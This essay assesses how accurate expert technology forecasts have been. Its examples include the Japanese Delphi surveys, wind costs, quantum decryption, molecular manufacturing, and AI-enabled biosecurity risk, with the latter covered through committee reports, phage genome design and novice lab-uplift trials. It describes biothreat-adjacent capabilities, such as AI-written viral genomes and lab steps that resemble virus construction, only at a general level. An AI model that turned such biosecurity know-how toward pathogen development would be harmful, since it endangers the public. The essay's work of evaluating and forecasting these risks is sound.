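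Summaries usually report that about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys came true. According to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), twelve panels of experts judged in 2009 whether each topic had been fully realised, partially realised or not realised, and the 70 percent includes the partially realised topics. The panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to determine. The figure is therefore evidence about whether the technologies arrived, but not about whether the predicted dates were accurate.

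Partial realisation makes up most of the total. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

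These percentages cannot serve as a calibration test, because some topics were not yet due after 20 years. But for anyone who needed the whole technology, about one in ten topics in the 1992 survey had been realised by then. According to Yokoo, more topics become fully realised with time, while the share not realised at all stays at about 30 percent. Those topics may be impossible to achieve within decades, or the world may have lost interest in them.

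The forecast date for preventing the spread of cancer, for example, kept moving later. Respondents to the 1977 survey expected it by 1993. The next three surveys moved the date to 1999 or 2003, then to 2002 or 2005, and then to 2007 or 2011. Each of these three gave two dates because both the medical and the life science panels considered the topic. Respondents to the ninth survey, in 2009 and 2010, expected general clinical use by 2032. Every forecast date was between 15 and 23 years after the survey.

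This could be a reasonable response to ignorance, although it looks like a failure to learn. If a discovery has the same chance of happening every year, the expected wait stays the same however long people have already waited. A 1977 forecast with a median wait of 16 years would still leave a one in four chance of no success by 2009. One late cure is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, but if most of the forecasters' topics are that late, their medians are too early.

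Biologists have sometimes erred the other way, predicting advances too late. In February 1997, scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In a survey just before the announcement, experts had predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. Experts in the 1971 survey had been much closer, predicting a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which hide the forecasts of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

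Of 46 life science topics that the 1992 survey expected after 2010, the assessors considered 29 at least partially realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics were early. The life science result depends heavily on counting partial realisation. Yokoo lists 13 topics from all fields that came more than five years early, all of them only partially realised. One was clarifying how individuals age and using that knowledge in anti-ageing therapy, which a stricter assessor could easily have called unrealised in 2009. Dolly is better evidence of excessive pessimism, because nobody disputes the date of the announcement.

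Some topics also failed because they named the wrong solution. Respondents to the 1992 survey expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to connect almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. The surveys of 1987 and 1992 also included large solar cells of amorphous silicon, a cheap non-crystalline form, that would convert more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity. These never arrived, but cells of ordinary crystalline silicon passed 20 percent and became very cheap. Price and efficiency would have mattered far more to someone planning an electricity grid than the crystal structure.

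### Do specialists expect too much of their own field?

In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004), the Austrian economist Gunther Tichy used Germany's 1993 Delphi survey and Austria's 1998 one to test whether people who know the most about a topic are also the most optimistic about it. He found that optimism rose with self-rated knowledge, and that among experts who rated their knowledge highest, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. The difference was largest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. Tichy's explanation is that specialists are personally involved and underestimate how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to use it.

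The comparison was between groups of respondents, not between forecasts and outcomes. If specialists expect a drug in 8 years and everyone else expects it in 12, the specialists may know something the others don't, and they are too optimistic only if the drug takes longer than 8 years. Other evidence does suggest that early dates are usually wrong. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a follow-up with contributors to a 1969 Delphi study. Eight years later, they could see that their forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many had become disillusioned with the whole project.

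However, less specialised people are not obviously better forecasters. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that under half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. Forecasts of a technology's social effects were significantly worse than forecasts of the technology itself. Tichy recommends a panel that mixes specialists and others. This seems right, since an organiser can then see whether the people closest to a technology expect a different date and ask them why.

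### Wind and solar power were cheaper than experts expected

Experts on the cost of energy made the opposite mistake. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), by Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues, reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind power specialists. The median expert expected the cost of a unit of electricity from wind to fall by 24 to 30 percent between 2014 and 2030, depending on the type of turbine, and by 35 to 41 percent by 2050.

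Costs then fell much faster than the first panel had expected. In 2020, Wiser's team surveyed 140 experts, whose cost forecasts for 2050 were about half those of the earlier panel. With the 2014 cost of wind power set at 100, the first panel expected a cost of around 60 to 65 in 2050, and the second expected a little over 30. Nobody will know until 2050 which forecast is closer, but the first panel was too confident about the distant future, since five years of data were enough to halve a 35-year forecast.

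Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts with forecasts based on simple trends in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They checked both kinds of forecast for several energy technologies against costs in 2019. One trend they used was Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. The trend-based methods did better overall than the experts, but both underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. The researchers suggest that government policy and changes in the market sped up progress across the energy sector.

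An engineer who estimates the future cost of a wind turbine considers the blades, the tower, the generator and the improvements already in sight, but can't yet see most of the improvements that will come from building the next hundred thousand turbines. Solar panels benefit even more from repeated production, because a factory makes millions of identical units and can change its process every few months. A fusion reactor is a single enormous machine, so its builders get few chances to practise. The same scientist could therefore plausibly be too optimistic about the first working example of a technology and too pessimistic about the price of the millionth. Experts who correctly say that a dangerous technique is beyond amateurs today might miss how quickly mass production could make it cheap.

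### When will a quantum computer break encryption?

A quantum computer uses quantum states to do some calculations much faster than any ordinary computer can. Much internet encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and a big enough quantum computer could factor them. Since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed physicists and engineers every year for the Global Risk Institute in Toronto, asking how likely it is that someone will build one that big.

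The survey question is worded better than most. It asks how likely it is that a machine able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, in less than 24 hours will exist within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. Experts choose from seven categories, from under 1 percent to over 99 percent. Because one category is "under 30 percent", the organisers calculate two averages, using a low and a high reading of each answer. These put the probability within ten years at 17 to 31 percent in the 2023 edition and 19 to 34 percent in the 2024 edition.

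An increase of that size could occur without the experts becoming more optimistic about the technology. The ten-year period in the later survey ends a year later, and one more year of progress could account for two or three percentage points. If both surveys had asked about the same fixed date, such as 2035, the results would have shown directly whether opinions had changed.

The survey's 24-hour limit also matters, because a machine that takes five days would not count even though a government could lose secrets to it. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take eight hours and 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025, Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week. The qubit estimate fell because of better algorithms, not better hardware, which is a reason to have computer scientists on the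 panel as well as people who build the machines.

It is too early to score most of this. The five-year period in the first edition has ended without such a machine, as most of the experts expected, but people who think it is ten years away and people who think it is fifty would both have predicted that. The experts mostly agree that the machine is possible but disagree about the date, which is also what the RAND panels and the Japanese respondents had most trouble predicting.

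### Does AI make this record irrelevant?

People did the research in all of these cases. If AI does it ten times as fast, past delays of twenty years may be no guide to the next twenty years. The reasons for past failures help show which part of this objection is correct.

Yokoo gives 13 examples of important topics from the 1992 survey that were forecast to happen by 2009 but did not. Seven failed for purely technical reasons, including an HIV vaccine, room-temperature superconductors, and a way of checking large software for errors. More and faster research might have delivered some of these, though the vaccine would still have needed human trials. Five others failed because of social problems (two), cost (one), lack of demand (one) or a competing technology (one). One of the social problems was where to put nuclear waste, and designing a better container would not be enough to make a town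 accept it. The last of the 13, better cancer survival, failed for several reasons.

Faster research also shortens forecasting errors without necessarily removing them. Suppose a panel expects a technology in 10 years and it would really take 30. If AI makes all the work five times faster and the panel allows for that, the forecast becomes 2 years and the true figure becomes 6. The panel is then off by 4 years instead of 20, but still by a factor of three. If the panel ignores AI and still says 10 years, the technology arrives 4 years earlier than forecast, even though the panel underestimated the work required. An organiser therefore can't correct scientists' forecasts by simply adding 20 years.

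The RAND weapons panel faced a similar problem in 1964. It estimated when each weapon would be ready, both as things stood and under a government crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the experts expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. They agreed less when asked for a single date, because they then also had to guess whether there would be a crash programme. Scientists who forecast technology without being told how good AI will be have to make a similar guess about AI. The comparison is imperfect because the panel had seen crash programmes, such as the one that built the atomic bomb, while no biologist has yet seen a decade of research by AI systems better than any human scientist.

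Forecasts about computers have a good record even though computers changed rapidly, so rapid change alone does not make forecasting hopeless. But chip designers improved their product at a fairly steady rate, and AI that helps to build better AI might not improve so steadily. Some forecasts about AI can be checked within months or a few years, such as biologists' forecasts of its scores on laboratory tests and security experts' forecasts of its skill at writing exploits.

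Different AI-enabled technologies also call for different historical comparisons. Software for attacking computer networks needs no factory or clinical trial, so the computing forecasts are the best comparison, and experts should hesitate to assume long delays. For a new pathogen, the cloning of Dolly shows that a laboratory can suddenly achieve what its field expected to be two decades away, while the repeated delays in cancer research show that biological problems can stay unsolved for a long time even when researchers understand the organism well. A molecular factory, which would assemble products from individual molecules, is more like fusion until someone builds the first one. After that, if the factory could copy itself, solar panels might be a better guide.

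Scientists who know this history of missed dates sometimes conclude that nobody can predict technology, then add that a particular invention is at least fifty years away. *Overconfident Pessimism* points out that these claims contradict each other. If the date is unpredictable, some probability has to fall in the next ten years. An interviewer who hears "not before 2075" can ask how someone might do it by 2035.

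## Committee and interview assessments of disputed technologies

RAND and the Japanese government asked for dates, so later readers could compare the forecasts with events. When scientists dispute whether a technology is possible at all, governments and foundations more often appoint a committee or interview a few specialists and publish the conclusion in prose. The conclusion can be very reliable if theory can answer the question. Otherwise, its reliability depends on what experiments exist and which version of the technology the experts had in mind.

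### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nuclei fuse. The energy from fusion would heat more air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. The physicists became convinced that this would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the argument in full.

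The fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. So the three physicists calculated a ratio at each temperature:

Safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

Physicists could calculate the losses well because they knew how fast hot electrons radiate and that most of this radiation escapes through transparent air. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the worst case, in which energetic nuclei reacted practically every time they touched and all the energy stayed where the reaction released it. Even then, the safety factor (energy lost divided by energy gained) fell only to about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to fission more than a million kilograms of material, whereas the one tested in 1945 contained about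 six kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the 1946 report's conclusion that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

Opinion mattered less in judging whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere than in most assessments, because a physicist who doubted the result had to name a reaction that the calculation left out or an energy loss that it exaggerated. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it called for better measurements. The remaining risk was that the argument was incomplete, and a panel could sensibly have estimated the probability of that. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ruled out a self-spreading fire in the air or the sea.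 They found that the oceans could burn only if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Proving that an event is impossible is often easier than proving that a machine can be built. A single energy-balance calculation rules out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere, whatever the bomb's design. A machine works only if all its parts work, and a theorist who has checked almost all of them may have missed the one that fails.

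### Which molecular factory?

Molecular manufacturing would use machines to build products by placing individual atoms or molecules. K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny "assemblers" that could build almost anything. His more technical *Nanosystems* (1992) described a desktop factory. By his calculations, it could make a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and a set of these factories could double in number in the same time by building more.

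The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters between the two men. Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) also do precise chemistry without fingers.

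Smalley then took up the comparison with enzymes. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so an assembler that used them could not make anything unstable in water, such as a silicon crystal or most of the metals in modern technology. If the assembler didn't use water, Drexler had to explain what chemistry it would use instead. Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in what he called machine-phase chemistry, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong product, and that probably only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

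Smalley's first objection fails against the machine Drexler described, although it may work against some popular accounts of assemblers. The second is also weak as a general rule. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes a 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. The last objection is the serious one. It depends on how many reactions work, which neither man could settle by letter. An interviewer could have asked both men how many different reactions laboratories would carry out by mechanical positioning, with fewer than one error in a million, by 2015. Their answers would have been easy to compare with what happened.

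The proposal has also changed. In slides for a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) described devices that would assemble themselves from large molecules and work in a liquid that carried building blocks past them in solution. An expert who thinks dry chemistry with diamond is hopeless could consider this version quite reasonable.

One researcher with a doctorate in a relevant field, who spent about nine months studying molecular manufacturing, gave separate probabilities for different versions of it. The simplest version, a molecular machine that mechanically assembles small molecules into something useful, is certainly feasible because ribosomes already do this. The researcher gave about a 50 percent chance that a complex factory with stiff parts in a vacuum is possible, and 5 to 25 percent that such a factory could make a wide range of excellent products quickly and cheaply.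 The researcher called all of these guesses rough and unstable, but they show how one person could honestly answer "yes", "perhaps" or "probably not" when asked whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, depending on the version.

### Judging a design that nobody can build yet

In 2003, Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure, could be used in manufacturing. A National Research Council committee held a workshop with experts in February 2005 for the resulting report, *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found that self-assembly was feasible for materials and simple devices, since companies already made both that way. It then chose to consider the harder question of whether factories could build complex systems with molecular precision.

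Part of its answer concerned errors. If each step goes wrong with probability p and nothing corrects mistakes, a product that takes n steps will be perfect with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At one error per million steps, a product that takes ten million steps has about a one in 22,000 chance of being perfect. A factory can do far better by building parts that take 100,000 steps each and checking them before assembly. About 90 percent of the parts will be perfect, and it can discard the rest. So how practical a molecular factory is depends greatly on its error rate and on whether it can detect bad parts.

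The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict those error rates, or the speed, energy efficiency and range of reactions that such factories might eventually reach. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. The committee compared his arguments to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within fifty years of Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding experiments that would link the theory to something researchers could demonstrate.

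This was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, but both supporters and sceptics could cite it. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, pointed to the recommended experiments, while sceptics could point to everything the committee had declined to predict. The committee also wrote that a majority of nanoscale scientists thought it too early to judge the ultimate capabilities of such systems, but it gave no count. The chapter's one checkable date came from extrapolating a trend. The committee calculated that chipmakers would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years if they kept halving the size of their smallest features every five years, but warned that ordinary transistors would stop working first.

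Open Philanthropy, a foundation looking for neglected risks, conducted interviews instead. Between August 2014 and January 2015, its staff spoke to Drexler, his ally Chris Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone of MIT. They generally found it plausible that some form of the technology was possible in principle. Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that anyone could use soft machines, made of molecules such as proteins, to build the hard ones described in *Nanosystems*.

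The five disagreed more about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three thought it was further away. More than a decade has passed, but the money and agreement never came, so this forecast can't be scored. The interviewees agreed that an observer who followed the field closely would be extremely unlikely to be surprised by a dangerous advance, unless a government developed it in secret. This was probably their most useful answer for a foundation deciding whether to act at once.

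The panel had only five people, and two of them were among the technology's leading advocates. The foundation disclosed that the review's author had worked with Drexler and had not carefully weighed the technical arguments himself. He was also unsure which features of the technology each person thought realistic. He would have found out quickly by giving them a written list of versions of the technology and asking each person for a probability for each one.

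### Ten months with a diamond surface

Some researchers tried to turn the theory into experiments. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began in the early 2000s and hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. In 2023, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations reviewed its publications and asked Moriarty, who had run its only experimental team, what had happened.

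Almost all of the publications were theoretical. One typical paper studied how a tool could place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to hold the atoms with chemical bonds, since nothing else grips at that scale, and then release them at the right moment. In the simulation, the atoms bonded to the surface easily, but they tended to come off again when the tool was pulled away. A tool with germanium at its tip failed in four attempts out of five. In later, more detailed simulations, the same tool succeeded every time.

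The experiments never got far enough to show which simulation was right. To place atoms on diamond, researchers must first image the surface with an atomic force microscope, which scans it with a very sharp tip. Moriarty's group spent ten months on this and got a few blurred images. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The group had much more success after switching to silicon, where it used a tip to flip a mechanical switch made of atoms.

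The best calculation of a tool's shape was useless to a group that couldn't see what the tool had done. Moriarty learned this by trying, and a theorist who had never used the microscope would have had little chance of predicting it. The 2006 committee could not have known it, because the project began in 2008. The physicist learned it in 2023 by asking Moriarty, and Open Philanthropy could have done the same when it interviewed him in 2014.

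The physicist concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever came. But the failure on diamond is evidence about one material and a small, poorly funded effort. It is much weaker evidence about machines made from proteins or DNA, which researchers can already fold into boxes and other shapes. The estimate also assumes a constant rate of research, which advanced AI might change.

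### Could AI do without the experiments?

AI would probably speed up the search. The collaboration examined only a few tools and mostly one material out of an enormous number. AI could simulate many more, and the results might have led the group to start with silicon. It could also run the microscope, recognising and repairing a bad tip without waiting for a student. The researcher who gave separate probabilities for each version put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4 to 5 percent overall, but at only 1 to 2 percent if it had to come before AI transformed the economy. Most of the overall estimate therefore came from scenarios in which AI transformed the economy first.

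The case against is that some of the necessary facts, such as whether the germanium tool releases its load, are not in any paper, so a more intelligent reader of the existing literature would still not find them. Physicists know the equations that govern how a tool interacts with a surface, but can't solve them exactly for more than a few particles, so they use approximations and need measurements to find out where those fail. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Nobody has a comparable collection for mechanical chemistry on diamond.

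This argument shows that some experiments are necessary, but not how many. Protein folding is also far too hard for a computer to solve exactly in the worst case, but AlphaFold predicts most proteins well because the proteins in nature are not the worst case. The same may or may not be true of molecular machines. A chemist who says that AI can't avoid experiments should therefore specify which ones and how long each takes. If AI needs a hundred measurements instead of a hundred thousand, they would take ten days if robots can make ten a day, but about eight years if each one takes a month of preparing diamond and repairing tips.

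### Could AI design a virus?

A US National Academies committee faced the same problem with biology, where it had far more experiments to draw on. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), considers how people might misuse AI tools that learn from biological data. Fuller (2025) announced the report that March in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. The committee judged that available tools could already design simple molecules, including toxins, whose harm would probably stay local. For changing an existing pathogen, it thought the tools might predict some specific features, but that poor data and biological complexity limited them. It concluded that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch.

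The National Academies committee gave reasons that another biologist could check. How a virus spreads and how ill it makes people depend on many genes at once and on the host. To learn how genes affect these traits, a model would need genome sequences paired with measurements of what each virus does. More than 15 million sequences exist of the virus that causes COVID-19, but few come with such measurements. A design also has to be built and tested, and the committee thought that AI design tools did nothing to remove that obstacle, although better automated laboratories might.

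In September 2025, Samuel King and colleagues reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a well-studied phage, ΦX174, and used versions of Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences. According to Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, the team needed extra training, prompts and filters specific to that kind of virus. Of the team's 302 designs, 16 worked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the 16 as substantially new in sequence, but also reports a later study by Black and colleagues in which the only working phages Evo 2 produced were close to known sequences.

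Some readers may see this as a refutation of the committee, six months after it published. Whether it is one depends on the sentence:

- The committee's formal conclusion was that AI tools could not yet be used to design and build a transmissible agent "with epidemic or pandemic potential". The phages infect bacteria and say almost nothing about such an agent, so this conclusion stands.
- The statement that no tool could design a virus de novo is harder to judge. Elsewhere in the report, the committee describes de novo design as working without an existing example. King's team had an example, so the statement survives on that definition. Someone who took it to mean that AI could not write the genome of any working virus would have been wrong by September.
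- A caption in the report says that AI had so far overcome no design hurdles beyond those for molecules. That was out of date once an AI-written genome produced a working phage.
- The committee's point about testing holds up well. About 95 percent of the designs did not work, and the team needed a laboratory to find the ones that did.

All of these statements also described what tools could do in early 2025, so strictly speaking nothing that happened in September could make them false. This is a weakness of the format, because a government reads such a report to prepare for the next few years and may easily take "cannot currently" as "won't soon". The organisers could also have asked each member privately for the probability that, by the end of 2025, someone would report a working virus of any kind with a genome written by AI. A member who answered 2 percent would have a Brier score of 0.96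 on that question, and one who answered 40 percent would have 0.36. One question would prove little about either member, but the answers would have shown readers in March whether the committee expected its statement to last.

### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because these systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. They thought that making one was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be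 safe.

The scientists explained which biological defences might fail and why, which a survey would not have done, so an immunologist who disagrees can see which claims to dispute. Their time estimate is much less informative. "At least a decade" could come from someone who gives mirror bacteria a 1 percent chance by 2035 or from someone who gives them 20 percent, and those probabilities call for different levels of urgency. It would also be useful to know how the estimate changes if AI agents do most of the design work, since a laboratory would still have to make the mirror-image parts and get them to work together.

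### Twenty-one experts on AI and biology

Teran's horizon scan for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, drew on interviews and other discussions in late 2025 with 21 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The scan was meant to describe what to expect over three years, but its predictions are grouped into two periods, 6 to 18 months and 2 to 5 years.

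In the first period, the scan expects AI agents to become much better at using biological software, and laboratories to move towards rooms that need no people. New protein and genome models should need less laboratory testing to find designs that work. The scan also predicts systems that design an experiment, run it and use the result to design the next one. Within 2 to 5 years, it predicts, language models will probably manage biological work at least as well as human experts. Researchers might then specify what they want a cell to do and leave AI to design and make the DNA. But the scan expects models to keep having trouble with biology very different from their training data.

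The first period runs until about the middle of 2027, so it is too early to judge most of these predictions. The organisation's next scan, in spring 2026, found "steady, incremental progress", including better protein design and coding agents that make computational biology easier. These findings fit the predictions, but they would fit many others too. "Significant improvements" in how agents use biological tools could describe almost any year since 2023. A better question would be whether, by June 2027, a laboratory will complete 100 rounds of protein design and testing with nobody in the room.

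Teran is more open about disagreement than the two committees. Some of the experts thought that genome models such as Evo were revolutionary, and others found them disappointing. Some believed that biology already has enough data and needs only a system clever enough to connect it, while others thought the data were too messy and incomplete. This is the same dispute as the one about molecular machines, and it matters a great deal for how fast AI could speed up biology. But Teran doesn't report how many of the 21 experts took each side, so the split could have been 11 to 10 or 20 to 1.

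If a Delphi panel gives a 6 percent chance of an AI-designed pathogen by 2030, an official learns how worried to be but not what to watch for. The National Academies committee was much more helpful on that because it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which certain events would prompt a new assessment. For example, if researchers collect data that clearly link viral sequences to the severity of disease, the government should test whether AI models can use those data. If a model could "predictably" generate a new virus that replicates, the government should assess the risk of weapons.

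The phage result shows why such triggers also need numbers. King's team made new viruses that replicate, but only about one design in twenty worked, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as predictable. The committee could have set the trigger at, say, half of all designs working on the first attempt, and published each member's median estimate of the year it would be reached.

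## Biologists' forecasts of AI uplift, and the trials that tested them

A government can use a trigger to decide when to reassess a risk, but not to measure how much the risk has grown. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate this growth in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI showed some new ability in early 2026.

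### A test score that arrived five years early

The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an association of biological engineers, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. They had far stronger credentials than the 14 biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament. Seventy-eight percent had a doctorate, and 27 of the 46 said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

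The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3 percent. That rose to 1.5 percent in a scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers, although Williams reported that in 2022 experts and superforecasters had differed a hundredfold on the risk of extinction by an engineered pathogen.

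Most participants expected AI to reach that score after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared OpenAI's o3 model with a group of top virologists and found that it had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 also beat 94 percent of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties.

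Once o3 met the forecast's condition, the experts' own answers implied a 1.5 percent risk for 2028. But when the institute asked another panel later in 2025, after o3's result, the median was still 0.3 percent, even though the question covered a slightly wider range of disasters. The panels contained different people, which may explain some of the gap, but the wording of the condition probably explains more. Experts who thought the score was at least five years away had to imagine AI reaching it within about a year. They may have pictured AI that was improving very fast and could do much more than pass a test, but those other changes did not accompany o3's result.

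Another pair of answers also suggests that the experts did not separate knowledge from practical ability. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent in a world where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, slightly below the 1.5 percent for the test score. That difference could easily be noise, but if the experts had made the distinction, their estimate for the influenza scenario should have been much higher than for the test.

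The experts thought two sets of safeguards together could undo most of the increase. In the first, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. In the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median forecast for the influenza scenario fell from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent. The lower forecast assumes that the safeguards work and that no equally capable model is available for anyone to download.

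### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A test score doesn't show whether a beginner with an AI model can do laboratory work, so Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

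The researchers told the participants what to achieve but not how. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't copy itself. Together, these tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

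Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
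| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference for growing cells was significant, with 80 percent succeeding with AI and 63 percent without. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

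The trial was too small for what it set out to measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if it tripled them. For the core tasks, the data were consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

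The result is more precise in percentage points. The AI group did 1.4 points worse, and the largest plausible gain is about 7 points, by a standard calculation from the counts. So mid-2025 AI probably didn't turn many of these beginners into capable virus builders, but the trial can't exclude a doubling from 5 to 10 percent. That would still matter for security, because it would mean twice as many capable people in a population of millions.

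An earlier pilot at Los Alamos was even less conclusive. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had ten employees with no laboratory experience try to make bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. The paper reports totals of four and three after a second attempt. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, and one more success or failure in either group would noticeably change the comparison. The pilot was most useful for showing how AI fails at the bench. For example, an early version with vision and voice repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

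### Seventy-seven forecasts of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

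| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

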